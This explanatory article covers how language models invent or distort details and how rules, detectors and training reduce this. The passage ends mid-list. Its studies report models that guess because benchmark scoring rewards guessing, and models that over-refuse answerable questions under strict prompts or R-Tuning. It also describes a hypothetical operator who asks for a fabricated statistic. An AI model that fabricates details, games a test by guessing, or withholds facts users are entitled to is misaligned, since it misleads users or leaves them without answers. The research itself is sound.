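# Invented details and altered source facts in AI answers: how models are made to withhold them and how they are caught

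## Two kinds of error: inventing a detail and misreporting a source

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes put false details into otherwise sound answers. Some details are invented, such as a name, date, figure, citation or quotation that the model presents as real without any basis. Others misreport a text the user supplied. Researchers usually call both "hallucination", though papers define the word differently. Developers write rules instructing models to leave such details out, and they build detectors to catch those that still appear.

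### Why a false name reads as well as a true one

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. Developers first shape these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across a huge body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this writing contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Mistakes in spelling and brackets disappear as models grow because both follow patterns. No pattern determines a stranger's birthday, but the model still learns what birthdays look like and can produce a date in the right form.

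In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, all plausible and all wrong. The researchers also derived a lower bound on errors for facts like this, which follow no pattern. After the initial training, a model's error rate should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can change that, but a model can get a birthday wrong even if its command of language is sound.

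### A worked example

Take a short source, meaning a document, search result or set of data that the model has to work from:

> The programme ran at nine hospitals with 412 patients. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 18% in the year before to 15% in the year after.

A user asks for a summary of a source that says readmissions fell from 18% to 15% and names nobody. If the summary mentions "Dr Helen Marsh, who led the programme", it contains an invention. If it reports that readmissions "fell to 13%", it contains a distortion. A summary that says readmissions "fell by three percentage points" is sound, because the number follows by subtraction even though the source doesn't state it.

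Matching words or numbers is therefore a poor test. It would reject the accurate restatement and accept "fell from 15% to 18%", because both numbers appear in the source. Careful readers also disagree about some sentences, such as one that credits the programme with the fall.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

Researchers use two pairs of terms for these errors. The older pair comes from work on automatic summarising. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with the 500 BBC articles behind them. They called an error intrinsic when the summary misused material from the article, and extrinsic when it added material that the article neither contained nor implied. One system made an intrinsic error by calling Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, a "former London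 mayor". Another made an extrinsic error by giving the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which the article never mentions. Paraphrases and fair inferences did not count as errors. By this scheme, "fell to 13%" is an intrinsic error and Dr Marsh is an extrinsic one.

Later papers define these terms differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input but redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues apply "extrinsic" to whatever contradicts the training data or external reality. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, require an extrinsic error to be both unsupported and untrue, whereas Maynez and colleagues included true additions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a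 test measures. Comparing two published rates of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

The other pair is faithfulness and factuality. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines factuality as consistency with world knowledge and faithfulness as alignment with a specific input. Under these definitions, intrinsic and extrinsic errors are both failures of faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, places fabrication under factuality instead. The claim about Dr Marsh fits both descriptions, because she does not appear in the source and the claim is also false if nobody of that name led the programme.

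A summary can be faithful to its source or factually correct without being both. Suppose all nine hospitals are in Wales, but the source doesn't say so. A summary that mentions "nine Welsh hospitals" is true, but the source doesn't support the word "Welsh". Now suppose the programme had 421 patients, but a typist swapped two digits in the source. A summary that gives 412 is faithful to the source but wrong.

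In the study by Maynez and colleagues, a system correctly dated the London election to 2016, though the article did not give the year. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place *according to the document* and answers "Paris", it misreports its source, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

How much true but unsupported material to tolerate depends on taste and purpose. Maynez and colleagues gave their annotators the summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, and all three annotators agreed on unsupported words in 76.9% of them. The journalists had written these summaries as introductions and drew on background knowledge, so a strict faithfulness rule would reject most of them. The extrinsic additions made by the models of 2020 were harder to defend, since over 90% were false.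 By 2024 Bao and colleagues had added a "benign" label for additions that the source does not support but that world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and that a reader would accept or welcome.

Models also differ in which of the two they handle better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on questions answered from memory and on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% on the documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. Newer models have replaced both, but the reversal would be hard to explain if both tests measured a single skill. The memory score counts only correct answers, so it does not distinguish invented answers from refusals to answer.

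None of these labels measures how much harm an error does. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a hedged error that the reader notices and discounts with a confident one that the reader acts on, but both get the same label.

### Why the two errors need different evidence

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, attribute much of the confusion over what counts as a hallucination to researchers not stating the standard they use. They imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation would probably call this an error, but one who tests general knowledge would not.

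Their remedy is to make every test declare three things: a reference world *W*, which fixes what counts as true; the view, or the part of *W* that the model can see; and a conflict policy *P*, which settles which record wins when two disagree. The tester then splits the model's answer *y* to an input *x* into its separate claims, *C(y)*, and a truth function *T* marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if

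*T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C(y)*.

When the formula is applied to the hospital text with the source as the reference world, "fell to 13%" is false, while "Dr Helen Marsh led the programme" is unknown, because the source neither names a leader nor rules one out. Under the strict definition, the invented detail is therefore not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about one of their own examples, a made-up population figure for a fictional country. To mark the claim about Dr Marsh as false, a checker needs a different reference world, such as staff lists, trial registers or publications.

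So a checker tests an invention against facts about the world and a distortion against the supplied text. The source shows that Dr Marsh is unsupported, but not whether she exists. A web search may turn up a Dr Helen Marsh, but it won't reveal that 13% should be 15% if the programme left no public record.

Finding the name in a search does not show that the statement is true either. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a fabricated entity, which has no real-world basis, from a fictional attribution, which attaches made-up information to something real. If Helen Marsh is a practising cardiologist who never worked on the programme, a search will find her name, but the statement about her is still invented.

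Models also invent details when they have been given a source. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a group of questions that test whether a model makes up a value missing from the supplied document. In the hospital example, such a question would ask what the programme cost. Reading the source is enough to justify leaving the figure out, but only the accounts could prove a given figure false.

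### What detectors examine

An entity is a named or countable detail in a text, such as a person, a place, a date, a reference or "412 patients". A claim is a single statement that a checker can test separately, so "Dr Helen Marsh led the programme, which ran at nine hospitals" contains two claims. A span is an unbroken run of tokens, such as "Dr Helen Marsh".

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built their detectors around entities because an entity occupies a definite span, which software can flag while the model is still writing. A checker that extracts claims has to wait for the whole sentence and then reword it, which breaks the link to particular tokens. The flagged spans are not always entities. In one legal example, the detector marked "at his residence in San Diego", which is a fabricated detail but hardly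 an entity. Checking entities alone can also miss an error such as "fell from 15% to 18%", because no part of the phrase is foreign to the source.

The usual test of a claim against a source is whether the source entails it. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a competition for software that detects entailment, uses a definition from Dagan and colleagues in 2006: one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. The hospital text entails "fell by three percentage points". The reverse does not hold, because a fall of three points could also be from 40% to 37%. The text contradicts "fell to 13%", and it is neutral on Dr Marsh. "Most likely" is a looser standard than logical proof, which causes many disputes about what a source supports.

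A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Judges make mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on answers about images, it flagged 78.3% of the contradictions that the annotators had marked, and 63.4% of its flags were correct.

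### How to read a detector's score

Suppose a detector gives each detail in a summary of the hospital text a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicion.

| Detail in the summary | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr Helen Marsh" | No, an invention | 0.9 |
| "412 patients" | Yes | 0.6 |
| "fell to 13%" | No, a distortion | 0.4 |
| "from 18%" | Yes | 0.2 |
| "nine hospitals" | Yes | 0.1 |

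If the operator flags everything above 0.5, the detector flags Dr Marsh and the 412 patients. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, here one of two, or 50%. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, calls this "sensitivity" or the "true positive rate". The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags by mistake, here one of three, or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also catches the 13% figure and raises recall to 100%. Lowering it to 0.15 catches no more errors and wrongly flags the 18% figure.

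AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. Google's developer documentation interprets it as the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random correct item. Here, two errors and three correct details make six pairs. The error scores higher in all except the pair of the 13% and the 412 patients, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

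Obeso and colleagues used a Claude model with web search to label their training data. To test this labelling system, they inserted 904 errors into 100 passages. The system found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Their best probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.90 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

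Such numbers can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entities are invented. At the labelling system's rates, a detector would catch about 40 of the 50 but also flag about 150 of the other 950, so roughly four in five flags would be false alarms.

### What a refusal rule withholds

A refusal rule requires the model, or the system around it, to withhold any detail it cannot support. The model can still do the rest of the task. If it is asked to summarise the hospital text and name the programme's leader, it reports the nine hospitals, the 412 patients and the fall from 18% to 15%, and adds that the leader's name is not in the source.

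Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. If the user asks only who led the programme, withholding the name is the same as abstaining. Abstention prevents an invention but, as Bang and colleagues observe, it gives the model no new knowledge. Distortions have a better remedy because the correct figure is in the source. A system that catches "13%" can replace it with 15% instead of leaving it out.

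Withholding can also lead to over-refusal, in which the system leaves out a detail that the model could have given correctly or that the source supported. In the table above, a system that deletes everything scoring over 0.5 removes Dr Marsh, but it also removes the correct figure of 412 patients, which the user asked for, and leaves in the false 13%.

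## What the written rules tell a model to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a long document on how they want their models to behave. Both documents cover invented details under honesty and accuracy. Developers who build products on these models can add stricter rules in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

### OpenAI's three clauses

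The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns every instruction a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override root-level or system-level rules. A user-level default holds until a developer or user explicitly overrides it. Context can override a guideline implicitly, so someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing.

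Three clauses in OpenAI's Model Spec bear on false details. "Do not lie" covers deliberate falsehoods and misleading omissions. "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" covers mistakes. Under "Express uncertainty", the model should qualify its answer when it doesn't know enough to be sure. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the first two as user-level defaults and the third as a guideline. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness is a user-level default because it shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", and requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from it visible.

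The rule "Do not lie" probably covers few inventions, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. When a model writes "Dr Helen Marsh" because that kind of name fits the sentence, it may have no information that contradicts the name. Most inventions therefore fall under the other two clauses. OpenAI's list of risks fits this reading. It classes wrong medication doses and inaccurate information about people as "execution errors", in which the model understands the task but carries it out badly. The remedies it lists include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

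The difference in level matters when a user is impatient. If someone asks who led the hospital programme and adds "just the name, please", the model has a reason to drop its caveats, because context can override a guideline. The default against factual errors still applies. If the source has no name, the model can briefly answer "not in the source".

### How OpenAI ranks right answers, wrong answers and silence

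Under "Express uncertainty", OpenAI puts five outcomes in order, from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer.

The ranking places saying nothing below giving a correct detail and above giving an invented one. If the name is invented, "Possibly Dr Helen Marsh" is worse than leaving it out, so a hedge doesn't excuse an invention. The ranking also counts against over-refusal, because a model that half-remembers a correct date does better to give it with a qualification than to say nothing.

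A model has to choose before it knows whether its answer is right, and for that choice an order is not enough. Suppose a confident right answer is worth *a*, a hedged right answer *b*, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −*c* and a confident wrong answer −*d*, where *a* > *b* > 0 and *d* > *c* > 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, hedging beats silence when *pb* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

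*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

By the same reasoning, dropping the hedge pays only when

*p* > (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

With illustrative values of 10, 8, 8 and 30 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the model should stay silent when its chance of being right is below 50%, hedge between 50% and about 92%, and answer plainly above that. If the penalties for both kinds of wrong answer were nine times as large, as they might be for a medicine dose, the model should stay silent below 90%. Many different thresholds fit the same ranking, so two models could both follow it and withhold very different amounts.

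### Four examples

OpenAI attaches short examples to its rules, usually pairing a reply that complies with one that doesn't. It uses only a few examples and picks hard prompts near the boundary of a rule. Four of the examples show how the rules apply to invented details.

One case in the written rules concerns a pill bottle with a blurry label. The model may report what it can read, explain that the rest is illegible and ask for a clearer photograph. If the user asks how many pills to take, the model must not guess the drug from the bottle's appearance and give the usual dose for that drug. That dose could be correct for the guessed drug but harm the user if the bottle contains a different one.

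Another example involves code that needs a hash the model has not memorised. A hash is a string of letters and digits that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and programmers use it to identify one exact version of a file or program. A model can easily produce a string that looks right, but a single wrong character makes the hash useless. The model can instead write the rest of the code, leave a marked placeholder for the hash and explain where to look it up.

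A question about the number of extinct megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, needs different treatment. Nobody has an exact count, because the total depends on how heavy an animal must be to qualify and which period the question covers, and because the fossil record is incomplete. Even a model with perfect recall could not give an exact number. Under the ranking, a rough figure with its qualifications is better than no answer, so refusing would be a fault here. Giving an exact-looking total without qualifications would also be a fault, because no palaeontologist knows the number that precisely.

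A model may supply made-up statistics when a satirist asks for them. The request is explicit, as it must be to override a user-level default. The figures are also not inventions in the sense that matters here, which is details presented as real, because the user knows they are not real. If the satirist later asks for the true figure, the default applies again. Someone who sees the statistic outside the satire may still believe it, and a rule about the model's honesty towards its user does little to prevent that.

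### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a Model Spec with its guidance regrouped around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made this change because more capable models need judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of the values, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

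OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as a strong default. A user can ask the model to argue one side, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This matters for distorted facts as well as opinions. If a manager plainly hopes that readmissions fell sharply, the model still should not change 15% to 13%.

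In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one and called them "philosophically and practically similar". The levels of authority work as before, with explicit instructions overriding user-level defaults and context overriding guidelines. By that logic, a model should still make up statistics for a user who asks for them in a satire.

Two of Mowshowitz's criticisms concern invented details. OpenAI used to list execution errors separately from misaligned goals, but the new version merges them into failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, with good reason, because knowingly supplying a false hash is a different and more worrying fault than guessing one through poor knowledge of one's own limits. Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the new examples too many considerations point to the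 same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. The older pill bottle example is open to a similar complaint, since few people would defend guessing. The megafauna question is more instructive because both a flat refusal and an exact number are wrong.

### Anthropic's description of an honest character

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, mostly describes the character they want Claude to have. Honesty is one of the main traits, and three parts of it bear on false details. Claude should be truthful, sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true. It should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has and admitting when it doesn't know. It should also be non-deceptive, never trying to create a false impression through a false statement or a true one with misleading emphasis.

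The rule "Do not lie" does little to prevent invention, because truthfulness is measured against what the model believes, and a model that invents a name may have no belief about it either way. Calibration is therefore the main rule against invention. The rule against deception also covers some statements that are accurate word by word but misleading. A summary could report accurately that readmissions fell after the programme began, but arrange its sentences so that the reader concludes the programme caused the fall.

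Anthropic's honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. When Claude writes a persuasive essay on request or plays a character, the shared understanding is that the words don't express its own view. Claude can therefore also write made-up figures for the satirist because the norms don't cover them, whereas OpenAI's rules allow the figures because the request overrides a default.

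The two approaches can give different results when someone other than the reader asks for the falsehood. For example, a company might instruct its customer-service model to quote an invented satisfaction rate. Under OpenAI's levels, a developer's explicit instruction can override a user-level default, although higher rules, such as those against breaking the law, may still block it. Under Anthropic's approach, the honesty norm applies because the customer would take the figure as a sincere claim. Askell and Carlsmith also place honesty among the ethical commitments that generally outweigh helpfulness to the businesses that use Claude.

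### A ranked rule or a described trait

OpenAI argues for explicit rules partly on grounds of accountability. Published rules let outsiders tell whether a given behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, and object to the choice. A model also has only the conversation to work from, usually without information about what the user will do with an answer, so settling some judgements in advance makes its behaviour more predictable. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence would not remove the need for rules, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. One such trade-off is how to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against that of no answer.

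Askell and Carlsmith grant that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But they object that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. In their example, Claude is taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person. It might generalise that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user. A rule against unsupported details could cause similar problems. A model trained to reply "not in the source" whenever a phrase is missing from the text might refuse to report a fall of three percentage points that the source's figures imply, and might also become evasive elsewhere.

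Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions and accepts that firm rules make sense where errors are severe or individual judgement is unreliable. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will not capture everything that matters, and gives communicating uncertainty well as an example. Firm rules suit details such as a hash, a dose or a citation, because these are either right or wrong, a guess is seldom useful, and a violation is easy to identify, but deciding whether a source supports a paraphrase or a causal claim takes judgement.

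OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may produce right answers in training for the wrong reasons. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' written specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those specifications cover far more than invented details, so the figure doesn't show how often the models broke the rules discussed here. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own set of test scenarios and reported broad improvement across its models over time. It attributed a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer rules.

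### Putting the rule in the prompt

The simplest way to impose a refusal rule is to write it into the prompt, for example "Use only these documents, and do not make things up." This requires no training, and a developer can make the rule stricter than the published defaults. An instruction to use only the documents rules out "nine Welsh hospitals" if the documents don't say where the hospitals are, even if all nine are in Wales. It protects less against distortion, because a model that misreads 15% as 13% has no sign that it is inventing anything.

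AI companies also put such rules in system prompts, the standing instructions that their apps send with every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude. Its July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet required the model, whenever it cited an article, paper or book, to warn that it could not search and might have hallucinated the reference. An invented reference with this warning is still a hedged wrong answer, which OpenAI ranks below giving no answer. Claude can now use web search, added since then, to look up references.

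In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the effect of a "don't make it up" instruction when the source is very long. They condensed parts of *La Comédie humaine*, Balzac's cycle of novels and stories, into texts of set lengths, and inserted invented facts about the characters into each one. A model could not have learned these facts in training, so it had to find them in the text.

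Each model then answered 30 questions that tested literal extraction (reproducing a fact the text states), logical inference (drawing a conclusion the stated facts support) and faithfulness (not fabricating an answer the text lacks). The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could clearly infer if the story didn't state one. The strict prompt kept that instruction and also required the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither explicit nor implicit. It prohibited assumptions and inferences beyond the text, and ended with "Don't make it up."

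In the main experiment, the researchers tested each model with ten text lengths, up to the most it could take, ten positions for the inserted facts, and two prompts, for a total of 200 quizzes per model. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and a human who checked 60 of them agreed with its grades on 59. The four models were inexpensive ones that companies use for high-volume work, and newer models have since appeared. The table gives average scores under the standard prompt, then under the strict prompt.

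| Model and longest text | Literal extraction (%) | Logical inference (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272,000 tokens | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, 175,000 tokens | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat, 128,000 tokens | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

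Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax". In these averages, only ChatGPT-5-mini had a large loss. DeepSeek's model became more faithful and lost almost no correct answers, while Gemini's barely changed. The researchers describe Claude as improving in faithfulness, but its average fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.4%. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore help one model, make little difference to another and cause a third to withhold facts it was given.

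ChatGPT-5-mini's losses were concentrated in long texts. At its maximum length, the strict prompt raised faithfulness from 73% to 90%, but extraction fell from 89% to 72% and inference from 88% to 68%. Whether the strict prompt is worth using depends on how often users ask for something the text doesn't contain. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have no answer in the text and the other 90 ask for stated facts. At those rates, the standard prompt yields about 80 correct answers and three inventions, and the strict prompt about 65 correct answers and one invention. The strict prompt therefore loses 15 correct answers to avoid roughly two inventions. If half the questions had no answer in the text, it would lose about one correct answer for each invention avoided.

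The faithfulness score doesn't measure this loss. A model that replied "Not mentioned" to all 30 questions would score 100% for faithfulness because it fabricated nothing, but it would fail every question that could be answered from the text. A test can show over-refusal only if it also includes answerable questions and reports the results for those separately, as this one did.

In a second experiment, which produced worse failures, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili filled each model's input to its limit and scattered ten facts through the text in nine patterns. When the facts clustered near the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction and inference scores under the strict prompt fell to 0%. They support the effect of clustering with a significance test that compares ten correct answers out of ten under one pattern with none out of ten under another. But each model took only one quiz per pattern and prompt,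 so one bad run could have produced all ten failures, and the result is weaker evidence than the test implies.

The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer and never offered "Not mentioned" as a reply, while the strict prompt both permitted that reply and prohibited guessing. Some of ChatGPT-5-mini's gain in faithfulness may therefore have come from the permission alone. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that gentler wording would recover some of the lost answers but lead to more inventions, though they did not test any. Testing a third prompt that allowed "Not mentioned" without the prohibitions would show how much of the loss comes from the threatening language.

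## Training a model to withhold rather than guess

A rule in the prompt works only as far as the model already tends to follow it. Developers can also train a model to withhold what it cannot support by rewarding it for doing so. This training has to undo a tendency to guess, because the usual training and grading reward a guess over an "I don't know".

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the initial training, which produces what researchers call a base model. Their bound for facts that appear only once in the training text is a special case of a more general result. They turn the base model into a classifier: if the model gives a statement a probability above a set cut-off, the classifier calls it valid, and otherwise an error. The classifier then has to sort an even mix of valid statements and errors. If it gets a share *m* of them wrong, the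 share of errors in the text that the model itself writes is at least

2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at that cut-off. For birthdays *V*/*E* is tiny, since every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary initial training also keeps *δ* small, because a large gap is something the training would correct. That leaves *m*, which is large whenever no pattern separates right dates from wrong ones.

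Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to remove these errors because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still score an "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contained an invented detail.

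In OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, according to Kalai and colleagues. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

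The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

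For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The paper's figure of 2 is a mistake, since that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9, and at *t* = 0 it disappears, leaving ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests that developers compete on to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question, because a few specialised tests of invention would not outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a model that often withholds answers will beat one that guesses under some penalties and lose to it under others. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every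 threshold by adjusting how often it withholds.

### Are such errors inevitable?

Some researchers doubt that any training can eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which grading then raises. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no model can match the truth on every input. The proof treats both the truth and the model as computable functions.

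Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because other models can abstain. They imagine a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. It would fail as a base model because its output looks nothing like ordinary text.

Both results can be right because they treat unanswered questions differently. One requires a model to match the truth on every input, so "I don't know" counts as a failure, while the other allows the calculator and database to avoid errors by answering almost nothing. We can learn little from either result about a useful system, which would answer many questions and decline the rest. The important quantity for such a system is how many correct answers it loses for each error it avoids, and training experiments can measure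 this.

### Teaching refusals by example

The simplest method trains the model on examples of refusals. In R-Tuning (2024), researchers find the questions a model cannot answer, replace the answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result, meaning they continue its training on this smaller set. Wei, Yang and colleagues built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method in *TruthRL* (2025). They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if every answer was wrong, changed the target answer to "I don't know".

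They tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four collections of factual questions. When the models worked from memory, R-Tuning cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3% on average, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a more extreme case when they applied R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B with one set of questions and tested it on another, which was multiple-choice. The model had learned to use the refusal phrase much better than it had learned to recognize what it didn't know. It refused 87.8% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

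One weakness is that researchers fix the labels before training, while the model's abilities change during it. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the excessive refusals to this mismatch. Most newer methods use reinforcement learning, which scores the answers the model gives during training.

### Three rewards instead of two

Nearly all of these experiments use a procedure called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a reward *r*. The procedure then computes an advantage for each answer,

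*A* = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Researchers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model departs from its original behaviour, so that the new training doesn't ruin its other abilities.

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. A two-valued reward that gives −1 for everything except a right answer scores both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. TruthRL scores them 0 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the group instead consists of a right answer and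 an abstention, the abstention scores below the mean and becomes less likely.

In the tests from memory, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The two-valued reward raised right answers to 36.7% but eliminated abstention, so the other 63.3% were wrong. Qwen lost more right answers under TruthRL, dropping to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell to 12.9%. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, TruthRL raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong ones from 54.1% to 18.8%.

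### Rewards that vary with difficulty

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that TruthRL applies this threshold to every question, however hard. They estimate *p* as the share of attempted answers in the group that are right, and add 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention. The advantage therefore rises by 1 if every attempt is wrong and falls by 1 if every attempt is right. The benefit was slight. On a combined measure of abstaining when appropriate and only then, their method beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, about as many as we would expect if the two methods were equally good. Each method was trained only once.

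Gui and colleagues base the reward on the model's accuracy before training. If the model started with a share *x* of its answers right and a share *y* wrong, the reward is *y* for a right answer, 0 for an unnecessary refusal and −*x* for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a positive expected reward when *p*, the chance that the answer is right, exceeds *x*/(*x* + *y*), the model's original accuracy when it answered. A model that began with 60% right and 30% wrong should answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure, and the threshold is higher for models that were more accurate when they answered. The method also gives more credit to reasoning steps that are based on the required evidence. Compared with earlier reinforcement-learning methods, it lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.7 percentage points and raised the share of right ones by 1.6, averaged over three datasets.

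KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, decides for each group whether the question is within the model's reach:

- If at least one answer in the group is right, a right answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
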